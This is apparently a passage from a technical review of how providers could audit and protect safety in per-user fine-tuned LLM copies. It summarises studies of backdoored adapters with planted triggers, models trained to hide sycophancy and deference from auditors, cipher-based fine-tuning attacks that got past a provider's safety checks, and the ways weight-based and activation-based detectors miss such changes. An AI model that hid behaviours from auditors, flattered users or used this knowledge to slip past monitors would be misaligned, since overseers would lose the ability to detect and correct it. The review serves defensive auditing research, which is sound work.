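A sequential test ends as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, designed one for checking whether a model still behaves like an earlier version. Both versions answer the same prompts, and a program scores each answer, for example for toxicity. An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the two sets of scores differ. Each prompt multiplies the gambler's money by

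(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

Here b and b′ are the scores of the old and new versions. The function φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier prompts how to tell the versions apart, and ε is the most change the auditor will accept. If the true change is within that limit, the gambler can't expect to make money and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. An auditor who raises the alarm at $20 therefore has a false alarm rate of at most 5%, however often they check the running total.

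Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training, saving ten versions of each along the way. For Llama, the test detected almost 80% of the changes even in the versions closest to the original. It typically needed hundreds of prompts, and its false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

In a fleet of a million copies, a 5% rate could mean 50,000 false alarms. The provider could wait until the gambler has $1 million, which keeps the expected number of false alarms across the fleet to at most one. Since winnings multiply, this takes only ln(1,000,000)/ln(20) ≈ 4.6 times as many prompts. The provider also has to choose ε carefully, because a personal copy is supposed to differ from the base model. With ε at zero, even a harmless change of tone could eventually set off the alarm.

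This test stops early only if it finds a change, so it saves no prompts on safe copies, which make up most of the fleet. An older test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945, can stop early on safe copies too. Suppose the auditor wants to distinguish copies that fail on 5% of prompts from copies that fail on 1%. A refusal is 0.95/0.99 ≈ 0.96 times as likely from a 5% copy as from a 1% copy, and a failure is 5 times as likely. The auditor multiplies these ratios together and clears the copy when the product falls to 1/20. A copy that refuses every prompt is cleared after 73 prompts instead of 500, and each failure means it needs about 39 more refusals.

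### What auditing agents can find

An auditing agent is a language model that investigates another model with prompts of its own, so it can follow up a suspicious answer, which a fixed list of prompts can't do. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the risk of fine-tuned models from 0 to 10. Eight of the models were fine-tuned using known attacks, such as training a model to answer harmful requests in a cipher, and five were fine-tuned on harmless data. The agent audited each model 20 times with various sets of tools. The table shows how often it detected the attacks at a risk threshold that allowed 1% false alarms.

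| What the agent could use | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Chat with the original and fine-tuned models | 1.4% |
| A benchmark of 330 harmful prompts | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| The training data and chat | 20.3% |
| The training data, chat and a benchmark adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% |
| All of these, plus summaries of the whole dataset and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

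An agent that could only chat with the models found almost nothing. Access to the training data helped because it gave the agent ideas to try, such as writing a request in the cipher. For a personal copy, that data is the user's private history.

An audit using the training data and chat cost about $1, less than 1% of the $120 average cost of a fine-tune. Personal adapters are much cheaper to train. If a GPU costs $3 an hour, a 20-minute training run also costs $1, so the audit would double the price of a copy. In the illustrative fleet, one round of these audits would cost $1 million, find 203 of the 1,000 unsafe copies, and falsely flag 9,990 safe ones. The full set of tools would find 562 unsafe copies but cost more. With a single shared model, the provider could spend the same $1 million on one very thorough audit that covers every user.

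Egler and colleagues combined audits by running ten on each model and giving the reports to another agent, which investigated further. With no false alarms, this detected 49.4% of attacks, compared with 5.6% for a single audit using the same tools. But it would cost at least $10 per copy, and the test included only five harmless models, too few to establish a low false alarm rate. Even if 100 audits of harmless models produced no false alarms, the true rate could still be 3%, or about 30,000 false alarms in a fleet of a million copies.

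It's hard to tell how well these agents would find ordinary drift. Maya's copy wouldn't hide its faults behind a cipher, which should make them easier to find. But Egler and colleagues counted a model trained on Alpaca as harmless, although such training can weaken refusals. They report that some of the agent's high scores for fine-tunes they had counted as harmless were justified. In a fleet, an auditor would be looking for that kind of slight weakening. Claude Sonnet 4 is well behind current models, so an agent built today would probably do better.

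In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested for habits closer to the faults of a personal copy. They used LoRA adapters to give each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery and excessive deference to users, and trained the models not to admit to them. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which has another model write varied openings for the target model to continue. These figures somewhat overstate the agent's ability, because it knew that every model had a hidden behaviour and it could make ten guesses.

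The agent found flattery easily because it appeared in ordinary answers, but it identified deference to users in only 17 of 64 attempts by chat. When it could also read summaries of longer test conversations, it succeeded in 41 of 64, so short tests may miss some of the habits that preference updates encourage. Models trained on example conversations, which personal training more closely resembles, were also harder to audit than models trained on documents describing the behaviour.

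A provider could audit some copies thoroughly and reuse what it learns on the rest. *Inoculation Adapters (2026)* had an agent hold 20 conversations with each of several models, kept the 50 prompts that produced the most harm in each, and then tried all of these prompts on every model. A provider could audit a few hundred varied copies this way and send the 50 worst prompts overall to every copy in the fleet. That would take 50 million answers instead of 500 million. It would find faults that several copies share, but might miss one that appears only when someone mentions Maya's cardiologist.

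### What fine-tuning services check today

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models already test the resulting models automatically. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company checks each finished model in categories such as violence, self-harm and illicit advice. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category it failed. It also advises customers to run their own tests.

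Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. Microsoft scans the training data before training and simulates conversations with the model afterwards. Customers can't change the thresholds.

Neither company's check can rule out an unsafe copy. Microsoft's four categories don't include flattery or false memories. OpenAI's safeguards didn't stop any of the eight attack models that Egler and colleagues studied, all of which were made through its fine-tuning service. Microsoft also keeps only the final verdict, deployable or not. This is good for privacy, but a provider with only a list of passes couldn't see that Maya's copy had been getting worse for months until it failed.

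The safety test can also change. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer describes a model that failed even though it was retrained with the same data, settings and random seed as one that had passed earlier. According to a reply, OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again. To separate drift in a copy from changes in the test, a provider should also run every version of the test on the unchanged base model.

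Fine-tuning services have handled large numbers of models, but more slowly than per-user copies would require. OpenAI once counted hundreds of thousands of models trained by thousands of organizations. A million copies updated weekly would need 52 million checks a year, one for each update.

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new organizations in May 2026, and remaining customers won't be able to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027, though existing models will run until their base models retire. Microsoft planned to keep offering GPT-4o fine-tuning to customers who signed up by the end of March 2026. Neither service was built for personal assistants, but with fewer such services, people will get less practical experience checking many fine-tuned models.

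### Testing copies in groups

If the copies are similar enough, a provider may not need to test them one by one. *Efficient Neural Network based Classification and Outlier Detection for Image Moderation (2023)* describes Dorfman testing, a method that many laboratories used for COVID-19. A laboratory mixes several people's samples and tests the mixture. A negative result clears the whole group, and after a positive result the laboratory tests each person separately. With groups of g and a share p of unsafe copies, the number of tests per copy is

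1/g + 1 − (1 − p)ᵍ

If 0.1% of copies are unsafe, groups of 32 reduce a million tests to about 63,000.

The difficulty is how to mix adapters. The auditor could average 32 of them and test the result, but anything peculiar to one user would shrink to 1/32 of its strength. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape (2026)* gives this shrinking as a reason averaged adapters perform worse, and reports that the drop in performance grew as more were averaged. Adding the adapters instead would keep each at full strength. But if every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.5, which is typical of OPPU adapters, the sum of 32 equally large adapters is about 23 times as large as each one. That would probably wreck the model and trigger an alarm for every group.

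Mixing may hide safety problems in particular. Refusals usually weaken as a side effect of training, and in a mixture that side effect could fade at a different rate from the skill the training was meant to teach. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging (2026)* sets out to measure this difference by merging adapters with random or harmless ones. If side effects fade faster, a mixture could regain the lost refusals and still imitate its users well. *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates (2026)* warns that merging can also dilute safety that an adapter has added, and recommends reporting the worst result as well as the average.

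Group testing should therefore work best for faults that many copies have in common. Sui and colleagues found shared directions in users' adapters, which an auditor could test once for everyone. But a direction's effect depends heavily on the question. On film tags, differences between questions from the same user accounted for 82.7% of the variation in how strengthening these directions affected the model's errors. An auditor who tested a shared direction on a few topics could easily miss its effect on others. A fault outside the shared directions, such as one that a very unusual user might cause, would need a separate test.

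Federated learning, in which participants train one shared model by sending in updates, offers an encouraging example. *FedGT (2023)* looks for participants who send harmful updates. It puts participants into overlapping groups, and the server tests only each group's combined model. If every group containing a participant does badly, that participant is the likely culprit. The method worked on image classifiers, with a setup meant for a modest number of institutions. It is unclear whether it would work on a million language-model adapters, particularly since those adapters are supposed to differ.

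### When separate copies limit the damage

A fault in a shared model affects every user at once, while a fault in Maya's copy affects only her. Suppose a provider has a million users. A new shared model has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, and each copy in a fleet has the same chance independently. The expected number of affected users is 1,000 either way. But the shared model will almost certainly affect nobody, with a small chance of affecting all million users, whereas the fleet will affect roughly 1,000 every time. A provider that mainly fears a disaster should prefer the fleet, even though some harm is then nearly certain.

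But real copies aren't independent. They share a base model, a training method and perhaps a reward model, so a mistake in any of these could still affect every copy.

Faults in a shared model are also easier to notice. When OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, many people saw the same fault at once, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. If 1,000 users' personal copies had become equally sycophantic, each user would have seen only their own copy, and some would have liked how it behaved. The provider might have received a few seemingly unrelated complaints.

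A copy's drift can also harm people other than its user. A copy that flatters Maya mostly harms her, but a copy that explains how to build a bomb endangers people who have never used it. Someone who wanted that kind of help could open several accounts, train each copy differently and keep whichever complied.

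## Can unsafe adapters be found by reading their weights?

Reading an adapter's weights, known as weight screening, can reveal some kinds of harmful training and takes far less computing power than testing the copy with prompts. Researchers have used it to pick out adapters with reversed safety preferences or hidden triggers, but in most of these experiments they had made the bad adapters themselves and knew what to look for. Nobody has shown that weight screening can find a personal copy that has slowly become less safe through ordinary use.

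### Directions and strengths

The individual numbers in an adapter mean little on their own, so most methods start with singular value decomposition (SVD). It rewrites a weight change as a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a pattern in the layer's input, u is the direction in which the output moves when that pattern is present, and σ is the strength of the effect. Suppose ΔW is a matrix with the rows (2.4, 3.2) and (0.8, −0.6). SVD splits it into two parts. The first turns the input (0.6, 0.8) into (4, 0), and the second turns the input (0.8, −0.6) into (0, 1). Their strengths are 4 and 1, so the first part has 80% of the total. Doubling every number in the matrix would double both strengths but leave the directions and the 80% share unchanged, so size, concentration and direction are separate clues.

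Maya's rank-8 adapter has up to 512 such directions across its 64 matrices. An ordinary processor can quickly calculate the strengths in each matrix from an 8-by-8 table of numbers.

The clues then go into a classifier, usually logistic regression, which multiplies each clue by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the adapter is bad. To learn the weights, it needs correctly labeled examples of good and bad adapters. Researchers usually report its performance as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad adapter gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

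### Adapters trained on reversed preferences

Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, made 38 adapters for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Ten healthy ones were trained on answers people had preferred. Another 14 were trained through direct preference optimization (DPO) to favour the answers people had rejected, eight for harmlessness and six for helpfulness. Ten more were made by "steering", which uses a formula to write a chosen direction into the adapter without training. The remaining four came from a pilot.

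The classifier separated healthy adapters from the others perfectly (AUC 1.00). It also perfectly distinguished adapters with reversed harmlessness from those with reversed helpfulness, although the two groups differed only in their training data. The most useful feature was how far an adapter's directions differed from those of the average healthy adapter. But the test sets had only two to five adapters of each kind.

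The classifier may also have partly recognized the training method, because the healthy adapters learned by imitating good answers and the bad ones learned through DPO. Paul didn't include any adapters trained through DPO on ordinary preferences. Maya's preference updates would produce that kind of adapter, and the classifier might flag it even if it were harmless.

Paul then sent the adapters 330 harmful requests. Those with reversed harmlessness preferences complied with 26.6% on average, compared with 11.2% for the healthy ones. Across 24 adapters, the classifier's score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with harmful compliance. The correlation overstates the score's usefulness, because the scores clustered near 0.001 for healthy adapters and near 0.999 for the DPO ones. The adapters with reversed helpfulness preferences also scored near 0.999, yet they complied with only 15.3% of the requests.

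Among the adapters with reversed harmlessness preferences, the overall size of the weight change predicted harmful compliance almost perfectly. But size is a poor predictor if the provider doesn't know what kind of training took place. In the pilot, the behaviour of adapters trained for 600 steps had drifted furthest, but the size and concentration of their weight changes were within 4% of the healthy average. A provider that retested copies only after unusually large changes would have missed these adapters.

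The classifier also failed on adapters made by a method it wasn't trained on. Trained on DPO adapters, it scored every steered adapter as less drifted than every DPO adapter, which gives an AUC of 0.00. The steered adapters produced gibberish, so the result may not apply to methods that produce working adapters. A provider that trains all its copies the same way could avoid the problem, but it might need a new classifier if it switched from ordinary training to a hypernetwork.

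### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. Ordinary tests rarely find one because the tester doesn't know the trigger, so screening the weights is attractive. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues planted backdoors with two triggers, the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:" (*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, 2026). Between 1% and 5% of the training examples contained the backdoor.

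For each of three small models, a classifier built from 400 harmless and 100 poisoned adapters correctly classified all 100 new adapters it was tested on, 50 of each kind. It used only twenty numbers per adapter, all from one layer.

Backdoors may be unusually easy to find this way. A rule such as "write HACKED after cf" is simple enough that it can dominate the weight change, like the part with 80% of the strength in the small example. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues translated the leading direction of Llama adapters into words. With 5% poisoned data, they could often read the rule directly, and a form of "HACK" ranked about fifth on average. With 1%, it was seldom among the top 20, although the classifier still detected the adapters. A gradual loss of caution in Maya's copy has no single trigger or reply, so it would probably leave a less concentrated pattern.

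The perfect score also comes from a narrow test. The backdoored test adapters had new random seeds but the same two triggers, and the harmless ones came from datasets that the classifier already had examples of. In the main tests, the adapters changed only one late layer, and backdoored and harmless adapters were much harder to tell apart when the change was in an early layer. The attackers in these tests also weren't trying to avoid detection. Even for this kind of backdoor, finding no false alarms among 50 harmless adapters is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 6%, which is far too high for a fleet of a million.

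The method in *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) needs no labelled examples, but it requires running the model. It takes the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices per layer. As the model processes ordinary conversations, the method records the highest and lowest similarity between the model's activations and each direction. It then flags any conversation that produces a similarity outside these ranges.

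This method flagged at least 93% of triggered responses in eight of nine backdoor setups, with false alarms on less than 1% of ordinary conversations. In the remaining setup, a low-rank adapter, it flagged 67% of the responses and only 27% of the prompts. Zhong and Raghunathan think this happened because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the conversations that set the normal range. The method worked much better with other trigger words.

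That failure is a bad sign for personal copies. If Maya's copy flatters her in most conversations, flattery will be part of the normal range from the start. Setting the range using conversations with other people wouldn't necessarily help, since an adapter can make a copy flatter everyone.

Setting the range also takes a lot of text. If a new conversation is no different from the earlier ones, it has a 1 in n chance of giving the highest value so far along a particular direction, and the same chance of giving the lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about

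2t/n

Guaranteeing a rate below 1% for all 512 directions in Maya's adapter would take about 102,400 conversations. That is about 200 times as many inputs as a test with 500 harmful prompts, although processing existing text takes less computation than generating answers. The provider could use public conversations, as Zhong and Raghunathan did, but would have to process them separately for every user's adapter.

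The same directions can also help an auditor find habits nobody was looking for. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public models and had GPT-5.1 describe the conversations with the most extreme values along each direction. In Qwen, 26 directions concerned emoji, compared with one or two in the other models. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emoji in half of its responses, while the other two used them in 26% and 6%. But the method can miss part of what a model was trained on. Political text made up roughly 2% to 4% of the samples they checked from OLMo's training data, yet none of OLMo's directions was labelled as political.

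### Image adapters and child abuse material

Some adapters for image generators are made to produce child sexual abuse material. A platform can't test a suspected adapter in the usual way, by generating images with it, because generating such material is illegal in many places. Two research groups have therefore looked for ways to recognize these adapters without producing any images.

In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) tested only harmless adapters. They trained 300 on synthetic faces of children, young people or adults, using age as a stand-in for the content they couldn't study. A classifier that used only the leading output direction in each layer identified the age group with an AUC of 0.993. They varied rank, learning rate and optimizer at random, and these settings couldn't be identified from the same directions, so the classifier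 was detecting differences in the training data.

As the share of children's faces in an adapter's training data rose from 10% to 90%, the classifier's probability for "child" also rose steadily, even though the classifier had never been trained on adapters made from mixed data. When the adapters showed a person's age only after a trigger word, the AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.83.

*Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) tested a method on 126 adapters made to generate abuse material. Authorized organizations held these adapters, and the researchers neither possessed nor trained any. The method runs the image model on random noise with the adapter attached, records the model's internal activations and stops before producing an image. It identified all 126 adapters across three image models, but also wrongly flagged up to about 4% of ordinary adapters, depending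 on the model. One of the models had only 18 abuse adapters, so finding them all is compatible with a true detection rate of 85%.

Classifiers that read only the weights did less well in that study, with AUCs between 0.68 and 0.87 on these adapters. In a separate test with adult content, they had partly learned a shortcut based on the size of the weight changes, which tended to be larger in adapters for explicit images. When Suriyakumar and colleagues scaled all the changes to the same size, the AUC fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while the method based on activations didn't get worse.

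For two of the three models, weights-only classifiers also separated one harmless dataset from another about as well as they separated harmless from explicit ones. This would be a serious weakness in a fleet, where every user's history is a different dataset. A classifier could learn to recognize a few users whose copies happened to be unsafe and fail on everyone else. Africa and colleagues checked for a similar problem with bird pictures from two sources. Their classifier had an AUC of 0.957 when trained on both sources, and 0.77 or 0.85 when trained on one and tested on the other. This suggests that its accuracy depended partly on the source, though it had also learned something about birds.

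These experiments are good evidence that weights contain information about the training content, so Maya's adapter is also a source of information about her. *W2T* (2026), a study of predicting an adapter's abilities from its weights, warns that such tools could support large-scale profiling. It recommends using them as aids to analysis, not as final judgments on safety.

### Adapters made for a different base model

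Some faults are much easier to find. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, applied two basic checks to public adapters. Each adapter had to list the right base model in its settings file and change the weights by more than a low minimum in total. Of 80 adapters sampled from search results for one Llama and one Mistral model, only six passed. Among the 62 that loaded, 41 listed a different base model and 11 barely changed the weights. Of another 120 adapters for three other models, 10% passed.

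Many of the adapters that failed would work on the base model they were made for, so the low pass rate doesn't mean that most public adapters are broken. It is closer to a measure of the risk for someone who searches by a model's name and uses whatever comes up.

Using an adapter with the wrong base model can do a lot of damage without being obvious. When Aharon and colleagues added an adapter made for Llama 3 to a combination of four made for Llama 3.1, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 61.5% to 38.1%. Yet the adapter looked normal in a quick comparison on ten short prompts. A provider of personal copies can easily prevent this by recording the exact base version with every adapter. An adapter that changes almost nothing is harmless by comparison, though Maya would be paying for a personal copy that is nearly identical to the base model.

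Neither check tests for harmful training. Aharon and colleagues point out that an adapter can pass both and still contain a backdoor or weaken the model's refusals.

### Adapters in combination

Adapters that do little harm separately can do much more when added together. Aharon and colleagues combined four adapters that had passed their checks. Accuracy fell from 70.7% to 60.3% in mathematics and from 62.8% to 44.5% in programming. The loss in mathematics was roughly the sum of the adapters' separate effects, none larger than about five points. Halving each adapter's strength before adding them brought accuracy in mathematics back to 70.5%.

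They measured ability, not safety, but refusals could weaken in the same way. Several adapters might each make a model slightly more compliant and still pass a safety test that the combination would fail. Adapters can also interact, because each layer works on the output of earlier layers that other adapters have changed. Screening adapters one at a time would miss both problems.

Some systems build personal copies from shared parts. LINEUP, for example, has 32 shared adapters and activates four for each question, which allows up to 35,960 combinations. A provider could screen all 32 adapters thoroughly and still know little about most of the combinations its users receive.

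### Slow change in one user's copy

None of these methods has been tested on the kind of drift that personal training is most likely to cause:

| Study | Adapters or models | New training methods or data | Mild drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul | 38 | Failed on a different method | No, reversed preferences |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | 600 for each of three base models | New random seeds, same triggers | No, planted backdoors |
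| Zhong and Raghunathan | About 60 | Several kinds of attack | Ordinary habits, but no gradual change |
| Africa and colleagues | About 4,730 in all | Random settings and some new image sources | Graded mixtures of harmless images |
| Suriyakumar and colleagues | About 1,000 public ones and 126 made for abuse material | Adapters from many makers | No |
| Aharon and colleagues | 200 | Adapters from many makers | No, behaviour not screened |

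The mixtures of faces are the closest comparison to mild drift, because they show that a classifier can respond to a partial change. But Africa and colleagues knew which change they were looking for and had labelled examples of both extremes. Maya's copy might become more flattering, less willing to admit ignorance, or more helpful with dangerous requests, and each change could leave a different pattern in the weights. Paul notes that no public dataset is suitable for training a measurably sycophantic adapter, so researchers would have to make their own examples of flattery.

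A provider without labels could instead look for adapters that differ from the rest, which Africa and colleagues also tried. This worked well for adapters trained on textures or scenes, with AUCs of 0.96 and 0.92, but did no better than guessing for those trained on faces of different ages (0.49). In a fleet, such a detector would probably flag the adapters of people with unusual jobs or languages. It could easily miss a copy that had lost some of its refusals but otherwise resembled the others.

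Comparing each adapter with its own earlier versions would remove some of this variation, because Maya's job and language stay mostly the same. The provider would still have to tell a harmful change from a harmless one, such as one caused by a new hobby.

The most direct solution would be for a provider to test the copies of consenting users for refusal, flattery and false memories, and then train a classifier to predict the results from the weights. It would have to check the classifier on users whose adapters were not used in training. Testing enough copies could be expensive. If one copy in 1,000 is unsafe, the provider would have to test about 100,000 to find 100 unsafe examples, the number Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used for each model. It would probably also need to repeat much of the work after changing its base model, since each classifier in these studies was built for a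 single base model.

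## Can safety be protected in every copy without checking each one?

Safety can be partly protected without checking each copy. Several methods can keep a model refusing harmful requests about as often as it did before fine-tuning, and some need only the adapter from the user. But the main experiments didn't use adapters trained on data from real individuals, and they mostly measured refusal, so they provide little evidence about flattery or false memories.

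### Removing the unsafe part of an update

A provider can edit an adapter so that it no longer pushes against refusal. Suppose that a layer's output has only two directions, and that moving along s = (1, 0) makes the model more likely to refuse harmful requests. Maya's adapter moves the output by d = (−3, 4). Projection removes the part along s:

d′ = d − (d · s)s = (−3, 4) + 3(1, 0) = (0, 4)

Maya loses nothing from this correction if everything she gained from training lies along the second direction. But suppose her writing style lies along t = (−0.6, 0.8), which points partly away from refusal. The original adapter moved the output by 5 along t, and the corrected one moves it by 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, so she loses 36% of the personalization. Halving the −3 instead of removing it would keep 82% of her style, but it would also keep half of the damage to refusal.

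A real layer has thousands of directions, and researchers can only estimate which ones matter for safety. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, compare a model's weights before and after the training that made it a safe assistant, and find the main directions of the difference. They assume that changes within these directions are compatible with safety, so they keep that part of an adapter and shrink the rest. Each remaining part is multiplied by

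1 / (1 + E/E_ref)

where E is its energy and E_ref is roughly the energy of the part they keep. A part with the same energy as E_ref shrinks by half, and a part with nine times as much shrinks to a tenth.

To test this, they trained adapters on 19,000 harmless examples of following detailed instructions, mixed with 1,000 unsafe answers. The table also includes SafeLoRA, an older method that uses projection.

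| | Llama-3.2-3B: harmful compliance | Llama-3.2-3B: instruction score | Gemma-3-4B: harmful compliance | Gemma-3-4B: instruction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.7% | 73.6% | 2.5% | 76.5% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 60.6% | 83.0% | 48.9% | 84.4% |
| SafeLoRA | 62.1% | 80.9% | 4.0% | 85.1% |
| CSULoRA | 1.7% | 79.2% | 1.4% | 85.8% |

CSULoRA kept only 60% of the improvement in following instructions on Llama, but all of it on Gemma. SafeLoRA worked on one model and failed on the other, so a provider would have to test such a method again for each new base model. The comparison doesn't include an evenly scaled-down adapter, so some of CSULoRA's benefit may come from weakening the adapter.

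The method also has a theoretical weakness, because it keeps every change within the estimated directions, even changes that make the model less safe. An adapter that exactly reversed the safety training would lie almost entirely within those directions, so the method would leave it nearly unchanged.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) give a reason to take this seriously in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They trained models on harmful answers and kept only the part of the update within such directions. This made the models somewhat more harmful than keeping a similar amount in random directions. They also trained models on a mix of harmful answers and mathematics problems, then removed the part of the update within these directions. Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together, and mathematical ability fell faster than when they removed random directions. In all five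 Llama and Qwen models, safety overlapped with general learning, as s and t do in the small example. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call their directions a proxy for safety.

A provider can also restrict the change during training. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, leave the weights alone and train small edits to the model's activations, with a penalty added to the usual loss:

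loss = task loss + λ‖Pδ‖²

Here δ is the edit, and P picks out the part that lies along directions linked to refusal in the base model. Edits in other directions carry no penalty. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri tested the method on harmless data, which is closer to Maya's case. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, with the range of harmful compliance across three sets of requests.

| Training data | LoRA: harmful compliance | LoRA: task accuracy | RefusalGuard: harmful compliance | RefusalGuard: task accuracy |
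|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 34–39% | 81.0% | 3.5–5.0% | 79.3% |
| Medical questions | 33–38% | 79.2% | 4.0–5.2% | 77.5% |
| General instructions | 35–40% | 82.7% | 4.8–5.5% | 80.4% |

In a separate run, harmful compliance rose from 7% to 41% without the penalty, but only to 12% with it. Protection reduced accuracy more after training on ten harmful examples. RefusalGuard kept compliance at or below 2%, compared with 69% to 75% for LoRA, but accuracy in mathematics was 67% instead of 76%.

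I would treat these figures with caution.

After the mathematics training, the model with RefusalGuard refused 96.5% of the requests in one set, yet 24% of its responses were rated at or near the maximum for harmfulness. A refusal shouldn't get such a rating, so at least one of the two measurements is doubtful. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found far fewer harmful responses after training the same Llama model on school mathematics, so the LoRA figures in the table may be unusually high.

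Neither method needs more of Maya's data than training already uses. CSULoRA uses the finished LoRA adapter and two versions of the shared model, and requires a short matrix calculation for each copy. RefusalGuard adds a little work to every training run and can't repair an adapter that has already been trained. Neither study measured flattery or false memories.

### One safety adapter for everyone

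Instead of correcting each personal adapter, a provider could train a single safety adapter and add it to every copy:

W′ = W + B_safe A_safe + B_Maya A_Maya

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained such adapters on 4,000 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), each paired with a safe answer. On a separate set of jailbreaks, harmful compliance fell from 40.1% to 7.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 18.3% to 0.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 56.7% to 7.2% for Mistral-7B. Scores on a general knowledge exam fell by about one point for Qwen and Llama and by 3.5 points for Mistral. Retraining all of Llama's weights on the same examples almost eliminated harmful compliance but cut its exam score from 54.5% to 9.3%. Models retrained this way also often refused harmless requests.

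Mou and colleagues attribute the safety adapter's mild side effects to its directions being nearly perpendicular to the main directions in the original weights. Its directions may still overlap with those in Maya's adapter. If her adapter pushes the output by −3 along the refusal direction and the safety adapter pushes it by +2, her copy is still less safe than the base model.

The experiments don't settle this, because Mou and colleagues tested the safety adapter on ordinary instruction-tuned models without personal adapters. They also trained adapters for finance and programming and compared them with the safety adapter, but did not combine the two.

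A provider could build the safety adapter into the base model before any personal training. But extra safety training can be fragile. In experiments by Guo, Chen and colleagues, 100 harmless examples were enough to weaken it.

It is also unclear when a safety adapter leaves other abilities intact. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, found that a rank-1 adapter could make reasoning models much safer with little loss in mathematics, science or programming. The approach didn't work on an instruction-tuned model, although Mou and colleagues got good results with such models. Xue and Mirzasoleiman think an ability spread over many directions is harmed less by an unnecessary change than a narrow ability is. If so, a safety adapter might harm Maya's personal style more than the model's mathematics, and a provider that measured only general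 ability wouldn't notice.

A shared adapter needs no user data and adds almost nothing to the cost of each copy. But training on refusals gives a model no examples of correcting Maya when she is wrong or of admitting that she never mentioned something.

### Giving each user less to change

A provider can also limit how much of the model differs between users. Sui and colleagues' LINEUP fits only eight numbers to each user and shares the rest of the model across users. Li's table stores facts that the model retrieves only after particular words, so the model's general behaviour stays the same for everyone.

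With eight numbers per user, a provider could limit each number to a fixed range and test all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of the highest and lowest values. At 500 prompts per combination, the test would require 128,000 answers, regardless of the number of users. Passing wouldn't guarantee safety, because values in between could behave worse, and the test would cover only one selection of LINEUP's shared adapters.

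Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach (2026), in *Separable Expert Architecture*, put everything personal in a single folder of 2 to 5 MB per user. The base model and four shared adapters, for security, programming, data and general tasks, contain no information from users. Maya's folder would hold:

- four numbers that favour some of the shared adapters over others
- steering vectors, which the server adds to the model's activations in three layers to adjust style
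- a rank-4 LoRA trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers

Deleting the folder removes Maya's influence on the model without retraining. The provider would still have to delete her original chats and any backups.

To check a deletion, the system compares answers generated without the folder to stored answers from the unpersonalized model. The word frequencies were close enough in 82% of cases for one model and 89% for the other. Both sets of answers come from the same weights and differ only by chance, so the failures don't mean that traces of a user remained. The pass rate mostly reflects how strict the test is. Halving the allowed difference lowered the pass rates to 24% and 17%, and raising it by 50% increased them to 97% and 99%. The check can still catch a server that keeps loading a folder it should have dropped.

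Schneider and colleagues tested four invented users and didn't measure refusal. Their design doesn't prevent a copy from becoming unsafe, because even a rank-4 adapter may be large enough to do harm. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that training a rank-1 adapter can make a model refuse, so another rank-1 adapter might undo that training. Steering vectors could also push activations away from refusal.

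Limiting the number of personal parameters therefore works best if the provider also controls what they can affect. In LINEUP, the provider could choose the shared matrix V so that no user's eight numbers move activations along the known refusal directions. This would combine LINEUP with the idea behind RefusalGuard, but is untested.

These designs need the same personal history as other training, though they store less per user. They can fail to prevent flattery, since a model may need only a small change in style to flatter a user. Li's table is less likely to make a model flatter users, but a provider could still store a wrong fact in it.

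### Protections outside the copy

A shared filter is a separate model that reads requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. It doesn't depend on anyone's adapter, so the provider can test it once for the whole fleet. Suppose the filter catches 90% of harmful answers, the typical copy complies with 5% of harmful requests, and the worst copy complies with 80%. The typical copy would then deliver harmful answers to 0.5% of harmful requests, and the worst copy to 8%. Every copy becomes safer, but the worst still delivers harmful answers 16 times as often as the typical one.

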